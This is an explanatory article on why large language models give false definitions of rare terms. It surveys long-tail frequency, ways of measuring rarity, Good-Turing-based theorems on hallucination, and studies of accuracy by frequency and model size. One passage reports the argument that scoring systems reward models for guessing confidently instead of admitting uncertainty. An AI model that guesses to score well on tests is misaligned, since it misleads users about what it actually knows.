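# Hallucinated definitions and errors about rare terms in large language models

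## What rare terms are and how a language model comes to answer about them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and many people now use one as a dictionary. Current models define common terms such as "photosynthesis" well. When the term is rare, such as a doctrine from a narrow area of property law or a festival described on only one web page, the definition may be just as good, or it may be false but written in the same fluent and confident tone. A plausible but false or unfounded statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Fluency is a large part of the problem because it makes errors harder to notice. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that older language models often produced obvious nonsense, which readers caught easily, while modern ones make their mistakes in well-formed prose.

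A rare term is a real word, phrase or name that seldom appears in the text a model learned from. An invented term is a plausible word or phrase made up by researchers or users, with no established meaning. The two can look identical, and a model may treat them alike.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model processes a large body of text. One version of Dolma, an open collection used to train the OLMo family of models, holds more than 2.3 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable, and no step in this process checks whether a sentence is true.

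Training text contains millions of sentences of the form "X is a ...", so the model's weights hold a great deal of information about how definitions usually go. A word ending in "-itis" will probably be defined as an inflammation, and a capitalized name containing "Act" as a law with a year. The weights also favor the particular words that belong in a common term's definition, but for a rare term they may hold little beyond the general pattern. The model still assigns a probability to every possible next token and produces a definition. The same process produces the correct definition of "photosynthesis" and the invented definition of the obscure doctrine, but with less information to draw on for the doctrine.

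In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Each answer has the correct format, a day and a month, which is the part the model could learn from other people's birthdays.

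Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce errors even if the training text contained no false statements. A model could avoid these errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by only repeating documents from its training text, but it would then do poorly at the pretraining task, which is to match the whole distribution of language. Rare facts also get less training. In the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe the expected weight adjustment for a fact as proportional to how often that fact appears. They add that a generic continuation often scores better than the correct but unusual name.

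The second stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, and can teach it to decline to answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) concludes that good predictors may need such a stage to make up less about arbitrary facts that tend to appear only once in training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after post-training because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who tune models for such tests train them to guess. This is an argument about incentives, though, and post-training can also have the opposite effect. Badhe and colleagues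 cite work in which it made models hedge or refuse to answer obscure but harmless questions.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its trained weights alone, without documents or search. Closed-book question answering tests this knowledge. Researchers can also change a model's answers without changing its weights. With retrieval augmentation, a system fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. In-context examples are worked question-answer pairs, or sample uses of a term, placed in the prompt. Many closed-book tests include a few question-answer pairs only to show the expected format. Thinking is intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. It may help the model recall what it learned in training, since a model can fail to produce a fact even when its weights encode it.

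### The long tail

Some words and names are far more common than others. In a simple power law, for example, the number of times a term is mentioned could be ten million divided by its rank. If ten million terms were ranked from most to least common, the first would have ten million mentions, the tenth would have one million, the thousandth would have ten thousand, and the last would have one.

| Mentions per term | Number of terms | Share of all mentions |
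|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 or more | 10 | 18% |
| 1,000 to 999,999 | 9,990 | 41% |
| 10 to 999 | 990,000 | 28% |
| Fewer than 10 | 9,000,000 | 14% |

Nine in ten terms, nine million in all, have fewer than ten mentions each. Together they make up less of the text than the ten most common terms. A model can therefore predict most text well while storing almost no information about most terms. "Tail knowledge" refers to the facts and terms that each appear only rarely.

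Real counts follow the same general pattern. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, searched Dolma for the English names of the entities in a large public database. About two-thirds had fewer than 1,000 mentions, and about 5% had more than 100,000. These counts fall off less steeply than those in the table, probably because a database lists things somebody thought worth cataloguing.

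The rarest facts in the training text are stated only once. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If a collection of 1,000 birthday statements includes 200 people whose birthday appears once, the rate is 20%.

### Three ways to measure rarity

Researchers have not agreed on what to count when measuring how rare a term is, or on the threshold below which a term is rare. They have mostly used one of three measures.

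The most laborious measure of rarity comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted training documents that mention both Dante and Florence, assuming that a text naming both will often state the connection. Software first had to match every name in 2.1 terabytes of text to a database entry, which took about three weeks. The count is still rough. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 sampled questions, 33% contained the answer, 27% had something relevant, and 40% were no use. But simpler counts did worse for rare pairs. Among questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents mentioning just one of them no longer tracked whether models answered correctly.

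Wikipedia page views are much easier to obtain, since they take only a simple request to Wikipedia, and they work for any model, including those whose developers keep the training text secret. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used them to build PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities of widely varying popularity. Secrecy may matter less than it seems, because Kandpal and colleagues found that their document counts ranked questions very similarly across four separately collected web corpora, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Page views measure what people look up, which is only a stand-in for what appears in a model's training text, and a technical term without a Wikipedia article has no page views at all.

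The third measure is the number of exact matches for a phrase in a large corpus. Jung and Gonen (2026) use it in *PhantomBench*, a test built around made-up terms. They searched Dolma for each phrase in four styles of capitalization. They treated a term with no matches as non-existent, an existing term with at most 15 matches as rare, and one with at least 500 as common. This measure works for phrases as well as names, but a real term may be missing from the corpus, and newer terms hardly appear because the version they searched stops in 2023. A match also shows only that the phrase occurs somewhere, perhaps in a list, not that any text explains it.

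Page views can separate famous entities from obscure ones, but they indicate very little about which of two obscure entities appeared more often in a model's training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compared page views with mentions in 7.4 trillion tokens of training text for 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products. The average rank correlation was about 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. However, the sample included only the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type. The correlation would be 0.75 even if page views only separated those two groups and ordered the entities inside each group at random. Within the least-mentioned group, the correlation was about 0.10, and for places it was slightly below zero.

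A narrow range of counts lowers any correlation, so some of that drop is expected. But *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) also found a weak correlation, 0.335, in a less lopsided comparison between 2024 page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles.

All three measures can miss a rare meaning attached to a common word. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about the vocabulary of a fictional trading desk and restaurant group, then withheld the definitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of the questions wrong when the term was an ordinary word with a new meaning, but 25% when the word was made up, even though a phrase count would rate the made-up words as rarer. It got 15% wrong when an ordinary word kept its usual sense.

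Studies also use different cut-offs. "Rare" means at most 15 phrase matches for Jung and Gonen, fewer than 100 relevant documents in one analysis by Kandpal and colleagues, and up to 1,000 mentions in the strictest band that He and colleagues used. A result for one cut-off may not hold for another.

### How a definition goes wrong

Wrong definitions fall roughly into three kinds. In the first, the model invents the meaning outright. For example, a program described in *Definition Modeling* (2016) defined "incase", a variant spelling of "encase", as "to make a sudden or imperfect sound", which keeps none of the word's real meaning.

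A model can also confuse a rare term with a better-known one, or a word's rare sense with its everyday sense. Wu and Xiao describe a distribution contract in which "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit. Without that definition, a model applied the usual sense of the word and wrongly answered a question about whether the distributor must report misuse of a similar name that was not on the list. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes a more general version, in which two sets of statements share some wording, one set is much more frequent, and a prompt about the rarer set produces the answer that belongs to the more common one.

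The subtlest errors give a real meaning but omit or change a qualifier. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) created such definitions deliberately for *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*. An international standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it is trained. Their software deleted "of a neural network", leaving a definition that still reads well but no longer specifies what kind of structure is meant. Because the software introduced the error, this example shows what such errors look like but not how often models make them.

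This division is for convenience and does not come from an established scheme. The closest published equivalent is the error analysis in *Definition Modeling*, which examined 200 machine-written definitions and found faults in 140. Of the faulty ones, 32% were plainly incorrect, 23% were close in meaning but wrong ("adorable" as having the qualities of a child), 30% were under-specified (a captain as "a person who is a member of a ship") and 9% stated the opposite. The rest were mostly clumsily worded. These proportions come from a small network from 2016 and should not be applied to current models, but the categories are still useful. The boundaries between them are not sharp, since a definition missing its qualifier may exactly describe a neighboring term. Sorting an error also requires knowing the true meaning.

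### Wrong answers, abstentions and bad source text

A model can also decline to answer. Abstention includes saying "I don't know", saying that the term seems not to exist, and several less direct responses. Jung and Gonen distinguish five: expressing uncertainty, suggesting that the user meant a similar term, asking for context, guessing the meaning from the parts of the phrase, and declining to give the requested detail while still treating the term as real. The last is an odd kind of abstention because it would leave the user believing that the term exists. Of 64 abstentions that the researchers checked by hand, 17% contained false or invented information about something related.

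The meaning of a hallucination rate depends on how the test treats abstentions. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 wrongly and abstains on 10. Its wrong answers are 30% of all questions, 33% of the questions it attempted, and 75% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Any of these could be called the "hallucination rate", so readers can't interpret the figure without knowing its denominator. Jung and Gonen divide by all questions, which is simple because a made-up term has no right answer.

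A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often they are right, so that 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. A calibrated model still produces false statements if it answers every question. Developers can use its probabilities to choose a threshold below which it should abstain, but calibration alone doesn't make it abstain.

Finally, some false answers have little to do with rarity. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, lists poor-quality and outdated training data as separate causes, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds contradictory data. If thousands of pages repeat a popular misconception, a model can reproduce it, and more repetition makes the error more likely. If an officeholder changed after the training text was collected, the model may name the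 predecessor. Tail errors, by contrast, arise because the training text contained too little about the subject. In practice the causes overlap, since the only page on an obscure term may be wrong. Badhe and colleagues also count events after the training cut-off as part of the long tail, under the name "New Tail". That definition is too broad for measuring the effect of rarity. A fact newer than the training text has no mentions in it, however famous the fact has since become, so the model could not have learned it from that text even with more attention to rare passages.

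## Mathematical results on facts that training text states only once

The number of facts that a collection of text states only once helps estimate how many it omits. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for doing this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Two theorems about language models rely on this method, and each gives a minimum rate of false statements for a model that fits its training text well.

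### Estimating what a sample has missed

The missing mass of a sample is the probability that the next observation will be something the sample does not contain. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of things observed exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

Suppose someone copies 20 statements of people's birthdays out of newspapers. Seven give Albert Einstein's birthday, five Marie Curie's and four Charles Darwin's. The other four are each about a different local person. Four of the 20 statements are therefore about people who appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next statement is about somebody new is 4/20, or about 20%. Dividing by the number of people instead would give 4/7, or about 57%, which is much too high because most statements are about the three famous people.

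This works because removing a statement lets us treat it as a future one and check whether the other 19 mention the same person. In four of the 20 cases they don't, because the removed statement was the only one about that person.

Twenty observations are too few for a reliable estimate. Kalai and colleagues quote a result that, with 99% probability, an estimate from N independent observations is within 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 400 / N) of the true missing mass. This margin is about 6 percentage points for 10,000 observations and 0.6 for a million.

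### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied the estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They call a fact arbitrary if nobody can infer it from other sentences. One of their examples is that a named person ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, follow from rules that a model could learn.

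The setting is deliberately favorable to the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and the world does not change. The model generates statements without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala also assume that false statements of the relevant type far outnumber true ones, and that the training text gives no reason to think one unseen statement likelier than another. Then, with at least 99% probability:

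hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the hallucination rate is the share of the model's output that is false. Calibration here compares the model's probability for a statement with how often that statement occurs in real text, not with how often the model's answers are right. If 20% of real text consists of facts missing from the training sample, a calibrated model must produce unseen statements at a similar rate. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the model has no way to distinguish the true ones.

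Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about who ate what appear only once. A calibrated model would then invent about half of its statements of that type. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that the theorem makes it possible to estimate hallucination rates from simple counts in the training text, if the model is well enough calibrated.

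More training text does not necessarily eliminate facts that are stated only once. When entity frequencies follow a power law, the share of entities that appear exactly once often stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also delete duplicate documents, which can leave a repeated fact stated only once.

### From generating answers to judging them

Kalai and colleagues (2025) extend this analysis to include questions and "I don't know" answers. Their proof is also more general, and starts from the observation that anything able to generate answers can also judge them.

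The proof imagines a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the items are valid answers from real text and half are wrong answers picked at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test. It accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above a threshold, and rejects it otherwise. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates, ignoring leap years, and the threshold is 1/364. The model's mistakes on the test then put a floor under its errors when it generates answers:

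error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

A model can accept a wrong date by giving it a probability above 1/364, and it will then sometimes output that date. It can also reject a true date by giving it a probability of 1/364 or less. Real text then contains answers to which the model assigns low probability, and a calibrated model must give such answers about as much total probability as they have in real text. The few valid answers among them can account for very little of that total, since each has a probability of at most 1/364, so most of the rest goes to wrong dates.

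Miscalibration, written δ (delta), is the difference between the share of the model's own answers that lie above the threshold and the share of answers in real text that do. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If it were large, scaling all the above-threshold probabilities up or down by one factor would improve the model's predictions, so training would not have reached its optimum. The argument holds only if the model is flexible enough to make that adjustment.

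The inequality also covers errors not caused by missing facts. Trigram models, an older kind of language model, predict each word from the previous two. They cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same words beginning with "He", so they must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text they were trained on.

### The bound for arbitrary facts

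To connect misjudgments to facts stated only once, Kalai and colleagues define the Arbitrary Facts model. The correct answer to each question is drawn uniformly at random from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question. Each training example contains either the correct answer or "I don't know".

If no training example answers a question, training reveals nothing about the answer. One can therefore imagine chance picking the correct answer after training has finished. Whatever the model has learned, its judgments about that question will be right only half the time on average. The misjudgment rate is then at least about half the missing mass. The inequality doubles it, and Good-Turing replaces the missing mass, which nobody can observe, with the singleton rate, which a developer can count. The result is Theorem 2, which holds with at least 99% probability:

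err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The probability of a wrong answer when questions come up as often as they do in the training distribution. The denominator is all questions, and "I don't know" is not an error. |
| sr | The singleton rate: questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N |
| min\|E\| | The number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest |
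| N | The number of training examples (ln N is its natural logarithm) |
| δ | The calibration gap defined above |

The numerator of 2/min|E| is 2 because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". A revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* and gives the same bound as Theorem 3.

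The theorem guarantees errors only on questions that the training data never answered, and it uses facts stated once to estimate how many of those questions there are. Kalai and colleagues in effect prove this by describing a learner that memorizes every answer it has seen, even once, and guesses at random on the rest. With at least 99% probability, its error rate is no more than sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves that this learner is calibrated at every threshold. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a real model will remember a term that its training text defined once, or five times.

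### The birthday example

For birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.2 and 364 wrong dates, the term 2/364 is only about 0.005, but the term containing N can be large.

| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ | Maximum for the memorizing learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none (the bound is negative) | 0.329 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
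| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.201 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 | 0.200 |

If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 0.077 − δ with a million examples and 0.180 − δ with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong in this case, which is a good approximation only when N is large and δ is small. Below roughly 330,000 examples, the bound is negative even for a perfectly calibrated model. Because N counts examples of the kind under study, the theorem would guarantee nothing at this singleton rate for a narrow field with a few thousand definitions.

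The figure for a million examples is low partly because the end of the proof simplifies the result by merging two sources of sampling error into one larger term. Keeping them separate gives about 0.155 − δ. The theorem gives only a lower bound, so the true error rate may be well above it. According to the 2026 paper, follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship.

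The 20% is also an average over all questions, including the many about Einstein. The memorizing learner makes no errors on people it has seen, but when it answers about anyone else, it is wrong 364 times in 365. Someone who asks only about obscure people would therefore see an error rate far higher than 20%.

### How well the assumptions fit definitions

None of these papers tests the theorem on definitions of rare terms, so we can only infer how far it applies to them. That depends mostly on whether a term's meaning can be guessed.

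Some facts that people look up are close to arbitrary, such as the year of an obscure statute or the code number of a disease in a medical classification. Nothing in the word "measles" reveals its code. Coined words can be just as arbitrary, since "quark" gives no hint that it means a particle. But a model that has never seen the phrase "riverbed erosion survey" could define it from its parts. Kalai and Vempala similarly allow that a model might invent less if it learned people's habits, such as eating the same lunch every day. The parts of a term can also mislead, as in "moonmilk", which is a soft, pale mineral deposit found in caves.

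Many definitions combine a general meaning that the term's words suggest with details that they don't. The words "small claim" suggest a minor lawsuit, but not the maximum sum of money, which differs between jurisdictions. The theorem's reasoning applies much better to the sum than to the general meaning. Kalai and colleagues count a response with even one falsehood as an error, so a definition with the right general meaning and the wrong sum would count. If the reasoning carries over, errors in definitions of compound terms should mostly be in such details, but this is only a prediction.

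The bound subtracts 2/min|E| from the singleton rate, where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question in the collection. If a term's parts leave only ten plausible wrong meanings, 2/min|E| is 0.2, which cancels a singleton rate of 20%. One easily guessed term can therefore make the bound useless for a whole collection, so it makes more sense to apply the theorem to dates or codes separately than to a dictionary as a whole.

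Abbreviations fall in between, since they fix the initial letters but not the words. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund whose name did not match the letters. The theorem covers base models, not finished assistants like these, but the answers illustrate that four letters allow many wrong expansions.

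The theorem also assumes that each fact can be stated in only one way. This holds for dates in a fixed format, but a definition has many correct wordings. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact can be stated in several ways. A more immediate problem is that varied wording makes definitions hard to count. If two web pages define a doctrine in different words, they state one fact twice, but a program that matches exact text would count two facts stated once each and overestimate the singleton rate.

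Calibration is a reasonable assumption for base models, which have had only pretraining, but the evidence for it is indirect. Both papers reproduce a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (a form of post-training) and less so afterward. The chart measures calibration on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and Vempala note is different from the measure in their theorem. People also use models that have been through post-training, and their questions don't follow the same frequencies as web text.

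A bigger limitation for this subject is that many rare terms appear more than once in training text. The 2026 version of the paper gives several examples. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is essentially zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Dates in obituaries and details in town meeting notes may well appear only once. Book and article references should have a low singleton rate, since authors list their work on web pages, in CVs and elsewhere, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store references less reliably than a database of titles would. A technical term that specialists use is probably more like a reference than an obituary date. If it appears in eight documents, a model may still define it incorrectly, but this theorem does not explain the error.

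### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude from their paper's title that hallucination is inevitable. As a counterexample, the 2025 paper describes a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else.

Such a system can avoid errors without contradicting the theorem because its δ is large. Suppose a model correctly answers the 80% of birthday questions that its training data covered and says "I don't know" to the rest, although real text does answer them. All of its own responses have a high probability under the model, but only 80% of the responses in real text do, because the model gives the true answers to the other questions zero probability. So δ is 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate and leaves no guaranteed errors. Such a model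 fits the training text less well, which is why Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only for base models. They mainly attribute hallucinations in finished assistants to the way tests are scored. Even so, OpenAI's post about their paper describes hallucinations as "a fundamental challenge" for all large language models.

The opposing case comes from the theory of computation. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a function that gives the correct output. They prove that no model can learn every computable function. Cossio traces the result to diagonalization. Roughly, one lists all possible models and defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from the first model's, the answer to question 2 differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the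 list is therefore wrong at least once. The conclusion does not depend on architecture, training data or prompting, and Cossio infers that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination rather than eliminate it. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) also defends inevitability, as its title indicates.

Much of this disagreement comes from the definitions. Xu and colleagues' definition seems to count "I don't know" as a failure whenever the correct function gives an answer, because the two don't match. Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. A model that can't answer every question can still avoid saying anything false by abstaining.

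Diagonalization also explains little about rare terms. It proves that some failure exists among infinitely many inputs, but not that failures are common or involve obscure words. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the formal result but argue that the probability of such failures can be made negligible. In their subtitle, they deny that this kind of inevitability can explain practical problems with models. A lookup table would be enough for any finite dictionary. The singleton results are more useful here because they connect errors to something one can count in the training text.

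Still, the database counterexample is limited because it answers only a fixed list of questions, and people want an assistant that can handle questions its developers never thought of. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A model can therefore avoid hallucination in principle, but it may have to give up some correct answers to do so.

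### Innovation

Abstaining makes a model miscalibrated, but miscalibration does not by itself prevent false statements. Using Kalai and Vempala's framework, Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that hallucination depends on a model's innovation rate, the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training text. A model with an innovation rate of zero cannot hallucinate, because the framework assumes that all the training text is true. Their harder result is that a model that innovates at all will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

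The proof assumes only that true statements are scarce and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Suppose that at most K statements are true and that U is the set of statements absent from the training text. Any particular unseen statement is then true with probability at most K/|U|. If that ratio is one in 1,000, then with at least 90% probability, at least 99% of the model's innovation, meaning the probability it places on unseen statements, falls on false ones. This holds whether the model spreads that probability over many new statements, most of which are false, or puts most of it on one, which is probably false.

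Das and Srivastava show that a model that keeps innovating keeps making errors at a comparable rate, however large the training collection. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the collection grows and eventually guarantees nothing, so it doesn't rule out that enough data could eliminate hallucination. Kalai and Vempala avoided this by adding an assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, which Das and Srivastava show isn't needed.

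However, their result is much weaker in terms of missing mass, because the conversion divides the missing mass by K + 1. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 20%, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate of a calibrated model is at most 0.00002%. Kalai and Vempala's bound, with its extra assumption, can be close to 20%. The new paper therefore strengthens the claim that some hallucination must occur, but does not give a better estimate of how much.

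This framework also fits definitions less well than dates. It treats a statement as true only if the statement could occur in the source of the training text, so a correct definition in wording that the source would never contain counts as a hallucination. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which excludes inferring a compound term's meaning from its parts. Das and Srivastava partly address the wording problem with a second measure, which counts a statement as new only if its similarity score with every training statement is below 0.95.

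Das and Srivastava's experiments used n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. When they repeated Miao and Kearns's setup with artificial biographical records, the innovation and hallucination rates were identical, which they say might have been expected with such unstructured data. They also trained models on 2,350 customer reviews and had a human and four language models judge the output. The two rates were again close, but the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether anything in it was true. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern large language models.

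## Studies comparing accuracy with how often a fact appears in training text

The theorems don't predict how accurately a model will answer questions about facts that its training text states more than once, so researchers measure this. They take questions with known answers, estimate how often each answer appears in the training text, and compare those estimates with the model's accuracy. In most of these studies, accuracy rises with frequency. Researchers disagree more about whether larger models solve the problem of low accuracy on rare facts.

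### Counting documents

Kandpal and colleagues did the founding study. As described earlier, they counted the documents that name both the subject of a question and its answer. They took the questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard collections. They could compare two families of open models, GPT-Neo (up to 20 billion parameters, or weights) and BLOOM (up to 176 billion), with the text each was trained on.

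The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. At that rate, five times as much text of the same kind would add only about 7 points, which fits the researchers' view that collecting more text would not help much. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

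Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder regardless of a model's training data. They used Natural Questions items that five people had answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and scored each person against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, possibly because rare facts tend to be simple and their Wikipedia pages short. Confusing questions therefore don't explain models' lower accuracy on rare facts. But these people could read the text instead of relying on memory, so their scores don't show whether rare answers are as easy to guess as common ones.

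For rare pairs, accuracy did not track counts of just one of the two names, so a subject's fame alone probably doesn't explain accuracy. Training on a lot of text about Dante apparently doesn't help much unless the text also connects Dante with Florence. If the same is true of vocabulary, a technical term could appear in hundreds of indexes and course lists without a model learning what it means.

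Many of the counted documents were irrelevant, and such noise usually weakens a correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger than the measured one. A bigger problem for studying rare terms is the shortage of data on facts that appear in few documents. Most TriviaQA questions concern facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents. The researchers also discarded every question with a count of zero, which they attributed to a software error, and omitted frequency bands with fewer than 500 questions from their charts.

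### PopQA and its easy questions

*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced the PopQA question set because common question sets are mostly about well-known subjects. The researchers drew facts at random from Wikidata, a public database, and inserted them into templates for 16 types of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. One example, listed in the dataset collection *ballast evalsets*, is a question about the occupation of George Rankin, whose page gets 142 views a month, and the expected answer is "politician".

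The most accurate of the ten models tested, a version of GPT-3 called davinci-003, answered 35% of all questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular ones. The correlation between popularity and a correct answer was about 0.4 for davinci-003 and about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. Popularity makes less difference for small models because they also miss many popular facts.

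Even 19% probably overstates how much davinci-003 remembered. On questions that ask for a country, accuracy was high and had no clear relation to popularity, because the subject's name often reveals the answer. A model can recognize a village's name as Polish without ever having encountered the village. For relations with few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for a color. The scoring was also lenient, since a response counted as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it. Accuracy was lower on questions about directors, authors and occupations, which are harder to guess, and in the larger models it often depended strongly on popularity.

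Compound terms whose words suggest their meaning probably behave like the country questions, so a test made up mostly of such terms could show little effect of rarity on accuracy.

### Two forecasts about larger models

Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with model size. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its parameter count. The points lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit), so each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of percentage points. By extending the line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ (one quintillion) parameters to match the accuracy of people or of a strong question-answering system.

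The paper's introduction gives a much lower figure, one quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters, for competitive accuracy on long-tail questions. The two figures may come from different fitted lines, since an appendix repeats the extrapolation with other models and question sets and reports that the required size varies. Both figures are far beyond the range of the data. A quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of the largest BLOOM model, and a quintillion is about 5.7 million times. If a tenfold increase in size adds only a few points of accuracy, a modest change in the target accuracy or the slope can change the estimated size by a factor of a thousand.

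*When Not to Trust Language Models* was more pessimistic about the benefits of model size. On PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and davinci-003 scored 19%. Larger models improved mainly on questions about subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views. The researchers predicted that models of any practical size would not reliably recall facts about very obscure subjects. They suggested that earlier work had found larger gains because it used questions about popular subjects, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Kandpal and colleagues fitted their trend line to rare questions only.

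The two results may be closer than they look. If davinci-003 has about 175 billion parameters, the usual estimate for the largest GPT-3 model, then a rise from 15% to 19% is a little under 3 points per tenfold increase in size. A straight line with a slope that shallow would look flat on a chart. The comparison is rough because davinci-003's prompt contained no sample questions, while the other models' prompts contained 15.

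### How later models compare

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, measured how factual knowledge grows with size across many more models. The test has 1,400 questions, many of them about founding years, institutions and little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points. The gain varied greatly with how obscure the questions were:

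| Tier | First model in Li's reference series to answer correctly | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 28 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 30 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 8 points |
| 7 | None | 2 points |

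Li describes accuracy in each tier as an S-shaped curve. Accuracy is nearly flat while models are too small, rises steeply over some range of sizes, and levels off once most models answer correctly. This could reconcile the earlier papers, because models from 2022 may have been on the low, flat part of the curve for PopQA's obscure subjects, where increasing model size seems to barely improve accuracy.

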